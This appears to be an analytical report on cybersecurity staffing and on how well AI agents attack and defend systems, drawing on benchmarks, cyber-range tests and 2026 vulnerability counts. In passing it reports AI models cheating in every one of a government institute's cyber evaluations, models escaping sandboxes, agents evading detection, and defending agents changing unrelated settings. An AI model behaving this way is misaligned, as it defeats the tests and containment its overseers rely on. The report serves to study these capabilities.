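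Pay data provide only weak evidence of a general shortage. ISC2 found that 57% of respondents had received raises of between 1% and 9% over the past year and 20% had received none, whereas one would expect large raises if employers everywhere were competing for too few workers. The evidence is stronger for people with AI skills. US job ads that asked for those skills offered a median salary 14.9% above that of security ads overall, according to Markovic, though some of the difference may reflect more senior jobs.

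In 2024, 39% of ISC2 respondents blamed the shortage on budgets, which replaced lack of talent as the most cited cause. In 2025, a third said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. Asked to explain their skill needs, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and another 10% said they could find the right people but couldn't afford them. ISSA's *The Life and Times of Cybersecurity Professionals, Volume VIII* (2026) reports similarly close figures for why security work had become harder, with 36% naming budget pressure and 33% an understaffed team.

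Tight budgets explain why the stated need for workers is large while job advertisements are few, but they don't explain the timing of the fall in postings very well. Hiring freezes affected 39% of ISC2 respondents in 2025, only one point more than in 2024, and US postings rose sharply between those years before they fell. Tight budgets seem to explain a persistent shortage rather than the drop in 2026.

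Freezes and layoffs are also a poor guide to which organizations are worst off. They were most common in the largest organizations, where 32% of respondents reported security layoffs, compared with 17% in organizations with fewer than 100 employees. ISC2 suggests that small organizations have less to cut. Education had the lowest rate of any sector, at 11%.

Some employers are probably holding back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work. HRO Today reports that 36% of security leaders plan to invest in AI-powered security over the next one to two years, while 25% give priority to investing in people. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (September 2026) identifies AI as the leading driver of new security spending. With budgets nearly flat, spending on AI tools may well leave less for salaries.

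But a plan to buy software doesn't show that an employer cancelled a hire. Only 16% of organizations in the SANS Institute survey said AI had reduced their headcount, while 49% said it had cut the time they spend on manual analysis. The pattern of the US decline doesn't fit this explanation well either. Coker reported that postings fell in nine of the ten functions CyberSN tracks, and that those for chief information security officers fell by 39%. Few companies can have expected an agent to take over that job. AI may account for part of the decline, and that part may grow as agents improve, but the published figures can't separate AI's effect from a return to normal after 2025.

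Job postings are also a weak measure of how many people do the work. When fewer employees quit, employers need fewer replacements and post fewer jobs, even if the workforce stays the same size. One posting can fill several jobs or none. Some staffing needs never lead to a posting for a permanent job. In the 2025 ISC2 survey, 20% of respondents said their organizations outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 19% said theirs brought in third-party service providers.

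People who deny a shortage and people who insist on one disagree partly because they define it differently. There is little evidence that employers would hire millions more security workers if they could find them, but good evidence that many teams lack staff or skills they consider necessary, in large part because they lack money. Unmet need matters more than unmet demand for the offense-defense balance, because an attacker can exploit an unfixed flaw whether the school couldn't afford a second administrator or had no applicants for the job.

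### The labor that repairs depend on

Repairing flaws in time and catching intruders depend on four kinds of work: triaging reports of flaws, maintaining the software, testing and installing fixes, and investigating alerts that may indicate an attack. The workforce data cover these very unevenly.

These measures cover the investigation of alerts best. Companies usually give this work to analysts in a security operations center, a team that monitors an organization's systems for signs of attack. Those analysts account for 12% of security postings in the G7, and their managers are the sort of people who answer these surveys. AI has already taken over some of this work. Markovic describes AI systems sorting alerts and running routine checks while analysts supervise them, and 37% of organizations in the 2026 ISACA survey use AI to automate threat detection and response, according to Mascellino.

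Workforce data cover the triage of flaws only indirectly. Information Age lists vulnerability management, the work of tracking and dealing with known flaws, among the skills that employers struggle to find in recent graduates. In the 2025 ISC2 survey, 28% of respondents named application security as a skill their team needed. Neither finding shows how many reports are waiting to be checked or how long a check takes.

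These measures mostly leave out software maintenance. About 2% of the ISC2 respondents, some 320 people, were software developers. The survey asked about security at people's workplaces, so it isn't designed to capture volunteers who maintain open-source libraries. Job sites miss them too, because volunteer work has no vacancy or salary to count. Companies do advertise for people who build security into software, and CyberSN found 24,317 postings for one such role, DevSecOps, in the first nine months of 2026. But these employees mostly work on their own company's products, which may depend on hundreds of libraries that other people maintain.

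General IT staff often test and install fixes, but only about 1% of ISC2 respondents were network or system administrators, and 3% worked in education. A school district that advertises for an IT technician, who would spend part of each week on updates, may not appear in a count of cybersecurity jobs. Small employers are also scarce in the sample, and those with almost no security staff have few people who could answer the survey. Organizations with fewer than 250 employees supplied about 23% of respondents, while businesses with 200 or fewer placed 40% of US security postings in 2025, according to Coker. This suggests that the survey leans toward large organizations, though the comparison is rough because some of those businesses may be security firms hiring for clients.

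Even a perfect count of workers would not show how many fixes a team can complete before an attacker arrives, which is the quantity that matters in the models of repair. An administrator who automates updates may install more of them than three colleagues who need a committee's approval for each restart. In the old workforce gap, a district that wanted one more administrator counted as one missing worker whether it installed a critical fix the same evening or six months later.

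## What tests of AI agents show about attack and defense

Researchers test how much security work AI agents could take over by giving them tasks whose results a computer can check. Most of these tasks are attacks, so there is much better evidence on how well agents break into systems than on how well they protect them.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The oldest tests come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which people practice breaking into systems legally. A puzzle designer builds a small system, such as a website, with a deliberate weakness. The designer also hides a string of characters, called the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. A program checks the string that the contestant submits, so nobody has to judge how good the attack was. To test an agent, researchers put it in the contestant's place and limit how many tokens (pieces of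 text) it can process.

In *Cybench* (2024), Zhang and colleagues collected 40 of these puzzles from four competitions. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* still listed 55% as the best score on them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and it scored 100% on the 35 puzzles the company uses, with 30 tries at each, so Cybench no longer measures differences between the strongest models.

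The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a harder set of 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest, the expert tasks, typically require ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's next round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

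Despite that near-tie, the research group Epoch AI found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It noted that many early comparisons used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

Solving a puzzle shows that an agent has the skill the puzzle requires. But the agent knows from the start that an exploitable weakness exists, which an attacker looking at a real system doesn't know, and it can stop once it finds the flag. The puzzles also have no defenders watching for intruders. A recovered flag doesn't show how the agent got it, which matters because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The scores are for agents working alone, so they don't measure what a person could do with an agent.

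### Flaws in real code

CyberGym, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, uses real software instead of invented puzzles. The agent gets a project's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. A program scores the attempt by checking that the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* explains that because the agent doesn't know which functions are faulty, it has to work out how data moves through the whole project and which conditions an input must meet to reach the flaw.

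That paper listed 28.9% as the best CyberGym score. In Anthropic's tests, with one try per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 (from November 2025) scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67%, and Mythos Preview scored 83%.

An agent that scores high here can help defenders as well as attackers, because reproducing a flaw from a description is much of what a maintainer does in triage. This is still some way short of an attack, since the agent is working from a hint and making a program crash is usually much easier than taking control of it. A model can also improve at finding flaws without being equally good at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model without specific cyber training, got better at identifying flaws but is substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a model would seem to be more useful to maintainers than to attackers.

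Newer benchmarks test whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. According to the security company MindFort, ExploitBench has 20 serious flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent must get a real version of Chrome to run code of the agent's choosing. A collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley, developed ExploitGym, a large benchmark for the same skill, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

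noze's *GPT-6 Astra* collects OpenAI's results for the model of that name, which came out in September 2026. It scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. On a version of ExploitBench labelled June–August 2026, however, it scored only 39.0%. Older flaws have had time to accumulate public fixes and write-ups, some of which the model may have seen in training. The newer flaws may also simply be harder to exploit. Either way, the 39% is probably the better guide to a race against schools that haven't yet installed last month's fix. noze adds that OpenAI measured the highest cyber scores without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

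These figures are already a little old. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company found it better at discovering vulnerabilities.

All the tests so far have a known answer. In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to attack systems, explains that such tests are repeatable but only cover attack paths that someone has planted or documented. Models can instead search for new flaws in real systems, but the results depend on luck, timing and the choice of target, so they are hard to compare across models. As a compromise, Irregular gives each model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware under fixed conditions, with a security objective and no planted flaw.

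Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting what an agent will find difficult. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty group, which Irregular calls Elite.

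GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a new flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary user, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), which OpenAI defines as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both can be right if "well-protected" systems are less secure than "fully hardened" ones. Trailing-edge organizations are unlikely to have either kind of system.

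### Simulated networks

Breaking into one computer is only the start of most attacks, so researchers also test agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where exploiting one weakness helps an attacker reach the next.

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, which summarizes a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the best model in late 2024 completed fewer than 2 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April 2026 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's tests a month later, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version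 was also the first model to complete a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on these two ranges, reports that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used and that no plateau appeared. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore adds roughly the same amount of progress, so a score on a range depends partly on the tester's computing budget.

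Running an agent costs little compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 a run but didn't get as far. Across its ranges and narrower tasks, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

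A modest success rate looks better for the attacker when runs are cheap, because the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This assumes the attacker can fail four times without consequences. That holds on AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and where the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. In a monitored network, the first failure might get the intruder thrown out.

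AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for the model, describes a similar limit in outside tests. Mythos Preview got through a private range full of outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, weaknesses that many small organizations share. But it found no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Later models have found new flaws in up-to-date software, so the sandbox result is no longer reassuring.

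How well agents can evade detection is less clear. In spring 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that AI attacks produced noticeable alerts and were relatively easy to detect. Such alerts only stop an attack if somebody reads them in time. Results on Irregular's short, self-contained tasks give some reason to think that evasion improves more slowly than other skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models on 22 tasks. On longer scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes, average success rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models.

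### Tests that score both sides

Measuring the offense-defense balance requires comparable scores for attack and defense. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to measure both at once in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams were given identical machines with unknown flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address. The platform repeatedly checked whether each machine's services were still working and deducted points if they weren't.

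The 23 matches produced 46 results for each side.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker also captured an ordinary user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

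Agents patched flaws significantly more often than they broke in (*p* = 0.019). The difference was not significant when a patch counted only if it also left the services running (*p* = 0.81), or when the defender had to keep intruders out as well (*p* = 0.21). The two sides may still have differed, since there were only 46 teams. The 95% confidence interval for the last comparison runs from a defensive lead of 4 percentage points to an offensive lead of 30.

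The definition of success for the attacker matters just as much. Balassone and colleagues made the standard for defense stricter but still counted an attack as successful if the attacker got in. If the attacker also has to capture a user's flag, the attack success rate falls to 13%, close to the 15% for the strictest kind of defense. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 of those count as complete defenses. The results on the other 26 may still have been acceptable to an owner, at least where the services stayed up.

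In the match-by-match results, 14 of the 25 patched machines lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 unpatched ones. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Patched machines also weren't broken into less often. Attackers got into 8 of them, compared with 5 of the unpatched ones. Easy flaws may have been more likely to be both patched and attacked, and some attackers may have got in before the patch. But repairing one flaw wasn't enough to protect a machine that had others.

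The study is small and old. It used Sonnet 4, which is much weaker than current models, the agents sometimes needed human help, and 15 minutes is too short for most multi-stage attacks. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested and recommend to defenders. The experiment is still one of the few in which the same model had to attack and defend the same systems, and someone should repeat it with current models and more time.

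DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested both finding and fixing flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, though without an opponent. For the final in August 2025, the organizers inserted flaws into real open-source programs, and seven teams' automated systems had to find and repair them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the 70 inserted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied 11 patches for them. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) also cites the 18 discoveries. The average cost was about $152 per task.

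The systems in the challenge repaired 80% of the inserted flaws they found, which looks far better than what Balassone and colleagues' agents achieved, but the tasks were very different. The finalists had spent long periods building specialized systems, which worked on copies of source code where a bad patch inconvenienced nobody. The agents in the CTF study had to change a live machine while someone was attacking it. Good results in the challenge are evidence that agents can write fixes, but they provide little evidence about how many of those fixes organizations install in time.

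### Does a working exploit prove itself?

One argument is that attack will always be easier to automate than defense, because it is easier to verify that an exploit works than that a patch does. An attacker needs only one input that makes a program do something forbidden, and can confirm that it works by running it. A defender has to show that no such input remains, out of a practically unlimited number, and that the patched program still does everything its users need.

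Cheap checking helps an unreliable agent enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, whether it is writing exploits or patches. An attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of at least one working exploit and knows which one it is. The defender's tests accept every good patch, but also accept 20% of the bad ones. The share of accepted patches that are good is then

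0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 68%

More attempts produce more accepted patches, but about a third of those accepted are still bad. Only better tests or a human reviewer can lower that share. If the tests let through 5% of bad patches, it falls to 10%.

Training may widen the gap. AI companies improve models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding success, which is much easier when a program can check for success.

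The argument is weaker when the defender already has an input that crashes the program. As in the upload library example, the input that proves the flaw also tests the repair, so defenders can test a patch with any exploit a friendly researcher gives them. Regression tests, which check that a program's existing features still work, cover part of the other requirement. The AI Cyber Challenge could score patches automatically because it had both kinds of test.

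These checks are incomplete, however. A patch can block the one input that caused the crash and leave the underlying mistake in place. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* notes that benchmarks for patching cover few types of flaw and include few tests of normal use. The company Endor Labs tested whether agents can fix flaws in real code without breaking it. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, passed the functional tests on 59.8% of tasks and the security tests on 19.0%, so at most about a third of the changes that kept the software working were also secure. Endor Labs sells security products, and Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has strong restrictions on cybersecurity work. Even so, a maintainer who relied only on functional tests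 would accept many insecure repairs.

Balassone and colleagues propose nearly the opposite theory, that language models are naturally better at recognizing problems than at inventing attacks. They point out that their defending agents detected flaws on 61% of machines, while their attacking agents got into only 28%. But the defenders could read every file on the machine, while the attackers started with only its address. That difference in access could explain the result even if the theory is wrong.

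Attackers also lose their easy way to confirm success once they leave the test machine. An exploit that works on a private copy may fail on a target with a different version or configuration, and an intruder can't immediately tell whether an administrator has noticed them. So the argument applies better to writing the exploit than to the rest of the operation, which may partly explain why evasion scores have barely moved.

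Among defenders, a fix is easiest to check for the maintainer, who has the source code, the crashing input and usually some tests. A school that installs the maintainer's update rarely has automated tests of how the update works with its own systems, so its administrator may not learn that something broke until parents call.

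## Finding flaws in real software

In ordinary software, unlike in most benchmarks, an agent doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. It also has to choose where to look, because a large program can have millions of lines of code, far more than a model can take in at once. Good places to start are code that handles untrusted input, recently changed code, and code that resembles an earlier mistake.

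After picking a function, the agent guesses at a flaw and tests the guess, as in the upload library example. It might suspect that a visitor can supply a number larger than the programmer planned for, and run the program with such a number to check.

Mistakes in handling memory are the easiest to confirm because they tend to crash the program, and developers can switch on extra checks that stop it at the first illegal access. Other flaws don't cause a crash. For example, a school portal can show one family's grades to another without reporting any error. To confirm a flaw like this, the agent has to work out what the access rule should be and then show that a request got around it.

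Google's Big Sleep agent had an early success when it found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, developed the agent with Google DeepMind. According to SC Media, Big Sleep ran on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model and had a code browser, a debugger, a sandbox for running Python scripts and a tool for reporting results. The researchers gave it an earlier SQLite flaw and had it look for similar mistakes in newer code. They chose this approach because attackers kept exploiting close variants of flaws that developers had already fixed, according to the team, quoted in Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

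SQLite refers to columns by number and uses −1 to mark a special case. One function used that −1 as a position in a list, and so wrote to the memory just before the list. The agent noticed the unhandled case and wrote a database query that triggered it, causing a crash. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers couldn't find the same flaw by fuzzing, the standard automated method, which feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs. An agent that has read the code can directly write a query that triggers the flaw, which random changes seldom produce.

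By mid-2025, agents were finding flaws in large numbers. The AI company XBOW reported over 1,000 in a few months through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive such reports, and reached the top of the platform's US leaderboard (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*). Attackers also use AI to look for flaws. SiliconANGLE describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze flaws and check exploits, and criminals have since used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

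### The surge of 2026

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to AI-assisted searching by many researchers and companies. Only 442 of the CVEs came from Anthropic, which runs a flaw-hunting program called Project Glasswing. In the middle of the year, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a forecast for the full year that the actual count passed in September.

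Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. In October it fixed over 1,400, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, the previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In November it fixed another 1,093 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. Of the flaws it fixed each month, it knew of only one that attackers were already exploiting.

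Some of the growth in CVEs has other causes. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, the CVE Program has let more organizations issue identifiers, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws. But this can't explain the rise at established software makers. The 21 major vendors and open-source projects that Epoch AI tracked published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July 2026. Their monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, was roughly 490. Epoch AI says part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, as well as from better tools.

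Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September that vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Half of the flaws that AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium, so the AI-found flaws were more serious on average but no more likely to get the highest ratings.

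Google thinks this pattern largely reflects what researchers choose to target with their agents, which is often critical infrastructure. It also warns that public data undercount AI discoveries, so AI probably found some of the "other" flaws too.

The number of high-risk flaws grew from 131 in January to 350 in August, but these were still only 3% of disclosures (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). A Google analyst told Greig (2026, *Google*) that the company uses "high-risk" for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, with direct impact and no major obstacle in the way. Severity scores mostly measure how bad a flaw could be, and they put far more flaws in the top categories. In the monthly data from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), 51% of flaws published in 2026 up to November 21 were scored high or critical, up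 from 41% in 2025. An administrator who treats every "high" score as urgent would now have thousands of flaws a month to check against the district's software.

### Why attacks have not kept pace

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. VulnCheck calculated this by dividing the 495 flaws it first learned were under attack in the first half of 2026 by the number of flaws published in those six months. Some of the 495 had been public for years, so the figure is not the chance that a newly published flaw gets attacked. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell in the latest half-year because published flaws grew by 45% while newly exploited ones grew by 10%.

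The ratio of exploited flaws to newly published ones falls when publications surge, even if attackers behave as before. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2.5% of all flaws, half of them right away and the other half after a year. If 20,000 flaws are published every six months, the ratio stays at 2.5%. If publications then jump to 35,000, attackers exploit about 438 of the new flaws and 250 older ones, and the ratio drops to 2.0%. It recovers only when the delayed attacks on the new flaws occur.

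Counting only attacks within a fixed period after each flaw's publication avoids this problem. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as the 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Compared with the 1.4% figure, these counts are better evidence that attacks did not rise along with discoveries, at least in the first month after publication.

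Slow detection is a separate problem, because an attack isn't counted until someone notices it. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable systems as decoys, and during those six months it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's KEV catalog. A more recent case involves OpenEMR, free software for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. According to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026), attackers used eight of its flaws against VulnCheck's decoys in November, and none of the eight was in CISA's catalog by December 4. VulnCheck saw these attacks because it had set up OpenEMR decoys, but probably nobody has set up decoys for most specialized software, such as a parents' portal.

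A steady share also means more exploited flaws when the total is growing. Cornelißen reported in November that the share was still near 1.4%. If that applied to all 100,000 flaws, attackers would have started exploiting about 1,400 of them in 2026, including some 900 since the end of June. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogs, had only 674 by the end of August. So either exploitation rose steeply in the autumn, or the 1.4% was the figure from the first half of the year. Google's count of exploited flaws is much smaller than VulnCheck's, but it has grown by about 70%: Google counted some 18 a month between January and August 2026, compared with 10.5 a month the year before.

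Garrity identified 1,061 AI-found flaws, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity takes this as a sign that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. The comparison with the 1.4% for flaws in general also makes AI-found flaws look safer, because that figure includes attacks on old flaws, while all 14 exploited AI-found flaws come from a recent group. Among all flaws published in those six months, attackers exploited only about 0.6% within 31 days. AI-found flaws may therefore be somewhat more attractive to attackers than others of the same age, although many of them had more than 31 days to attract an attack. The largest AI search programs began only in April and May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

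Even with perfect detection, attacks wouldn't rise in proportion to discoveries. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* explains that many flaws are hard to reach, hard to turn into a working exploit or not worth an attacker's time. Many of the new discoveries also come from vendors repairing their own products. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026), and attackers may never have found most of them. An intruder who already has one reliable way into a school's server gains little from nine more. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, since criminals can use a single flaw against thousands of victims.

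### Whether the supply runs down

Long before AI could find software flaws, researchers debated whether finding them makes software safer. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) examined several years of published flaws and found no clear sign that the number left to find was shrinking. If the supply is practically endless, fixing one flaw hardly lowers an attacker's chance of finding another. Publishing it, however, alerts attackers to a flaw they might have missed while many systems remain unpatched, which mostly harms organizations that patch slowly.

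Ozment and Schechter had a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in its original code less and less often. In 2014 Bruce Schneier said the issue was whether flaws are sparse or plentiful, since fixing one makes much difference only if they are sparse.

It also matters how often two parties find the same flaw. If this is rare, a defender who finds and fixes a flaw probably hasn't taken it from any particular attacker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. The exploits and their underlying flaws stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined over 4,300 publicly reported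 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% of them are rediscovered within a year.

The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. The RAND exploits had been kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied popular programs such as web browsers, where many people look for the same flaws. Both estimates predate the time when thousands of people could run the same model over the same code, which should make duplicates more common. A group with 100 secret exploits would lose about six a year at RAND's rate, and 50 a year if AI raised the rate to 50%.

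An invented example shows how the number of new flaws and the rate of finding them interact. A body of software has 1,000 flaws, and programmers add 100 a year. Defenders and attackers each independently find 10% of the flaws a year, and defenders fix everything they find. Defenders remove 100 flaws a year, so the total stays the same, and attackers find 90 a year that the defenders missed. Agents then raise the share that each side finds to 50%. In the last two columns, AI-written code also doubles the number of new flaws.

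| Year | Flaws at start | Usable by attackers | Flaws at start, new flaws doubled | Usable by attackers, new flaws doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 600 | 150 | 700 | 175 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 550 | 138 |
| 4 | 300 | 75 | 475 | 119 |
| 5 | 250 | 63 | 438 | 109 |
| Long run | 200 | 50 | 400 | 100 |

Attackers do better for three years and worse after that, unless the number of new flaws doubles. If it does, attackers stay slightly better off permanently, even though the software ends up with 60% fewer flaws.

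Suppose that programmers add *I* flaws a year and that attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of the existing flaws each year. If defenders fix everything they find, the number of existing flaws settles at *I*/*p*, and attackers end up with *I*·(1 − *p*) usable flaws a year. Better search therefore helps defenders in the long run. If defenders fix only a share *r* of what they find, attackers end up with *I*·(1/*r* − *p*). An organization that can't keep up with repairs therefore gains little from better search, even in the long run. With 100 new flaws a year and a repair share of 30%, raising *p* from 10% to 50% lowers the number of usable flaws only from 323 to 283 a year.

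The example also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. The easy ones are usually found first, and a better method can then find flaws that the old one couldn't. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes how a team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Older GPT models found around 300 flaws. The team found about 600 with better workflows, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. Each improvement can start the surge again. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote the account, still hopes that AI will eventually finish searching the world's old software, after which only better models would find more flaws.

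### New flaws from AI-written code

How long the surge lasts depends partly on how many flaws agents add while writing code. In 2025 Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, gave more than 100 models 80 short programming tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. But Veracode chose tasks with a known way to go wrong, and those models are now old. In the more recent Endor Labs test of Claude Fable 5, at most about a third of the working changes were also secure, but the tasks involved code with known flaws. Neither figure measures how many flaws get through review and reach users, or how many a human programmer would have added.

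The amount of code matters as much as its quality. If agents triple the amount of code that people release and halve the number of flaws per line, the number of new flaws still rises by half. FIRST, an association of security response teams, says in its *Vulnerability Forecast Update* that more software produces more CVEs, and that forecasters are still learning to separate this effect from other causes.

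Many of the new flaws may never get a CVE identifier. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) discusses single-purpose applications that AI generates on demand, whose flaws won't appear in any public registry. If a school administrator has an agent write a sign-up form for parent-teacher meetings, no outside maintainer will send a fix for it.

Agents can also remove flaws before release. The Big Sleep team argued that this leaves attackers no chance to compete (quoted in IT Brew, 2024). For example, developers fixed the SQLite flaw before the faulty code reached an official release. Adkins and colleagues imagine software makers using agents to find and repair flaws as part of every release. For understaffed organizations, this is the most valuable kind of discovery because it leaves them no update to install.

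### How to tell whether flaws are getting scarcer

A fall in published CVEs would not be enough to show that fewer flaws remain. Help Net Security points out that a dip often means people were on vacation or sick, and the Arizona State team found flaws faster than it could report them. The decline in Microsoft's published CVEs from October to November is therefore weak evidence that its software has fewer flaws left.

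A better test would be to run the same model, with the same budget, on each new version of a program. If it found fewer serious flaws each time, the flaws it can find would be running out. A stronger model should then search the same versions to check whether many harder-to-find flaws remain.

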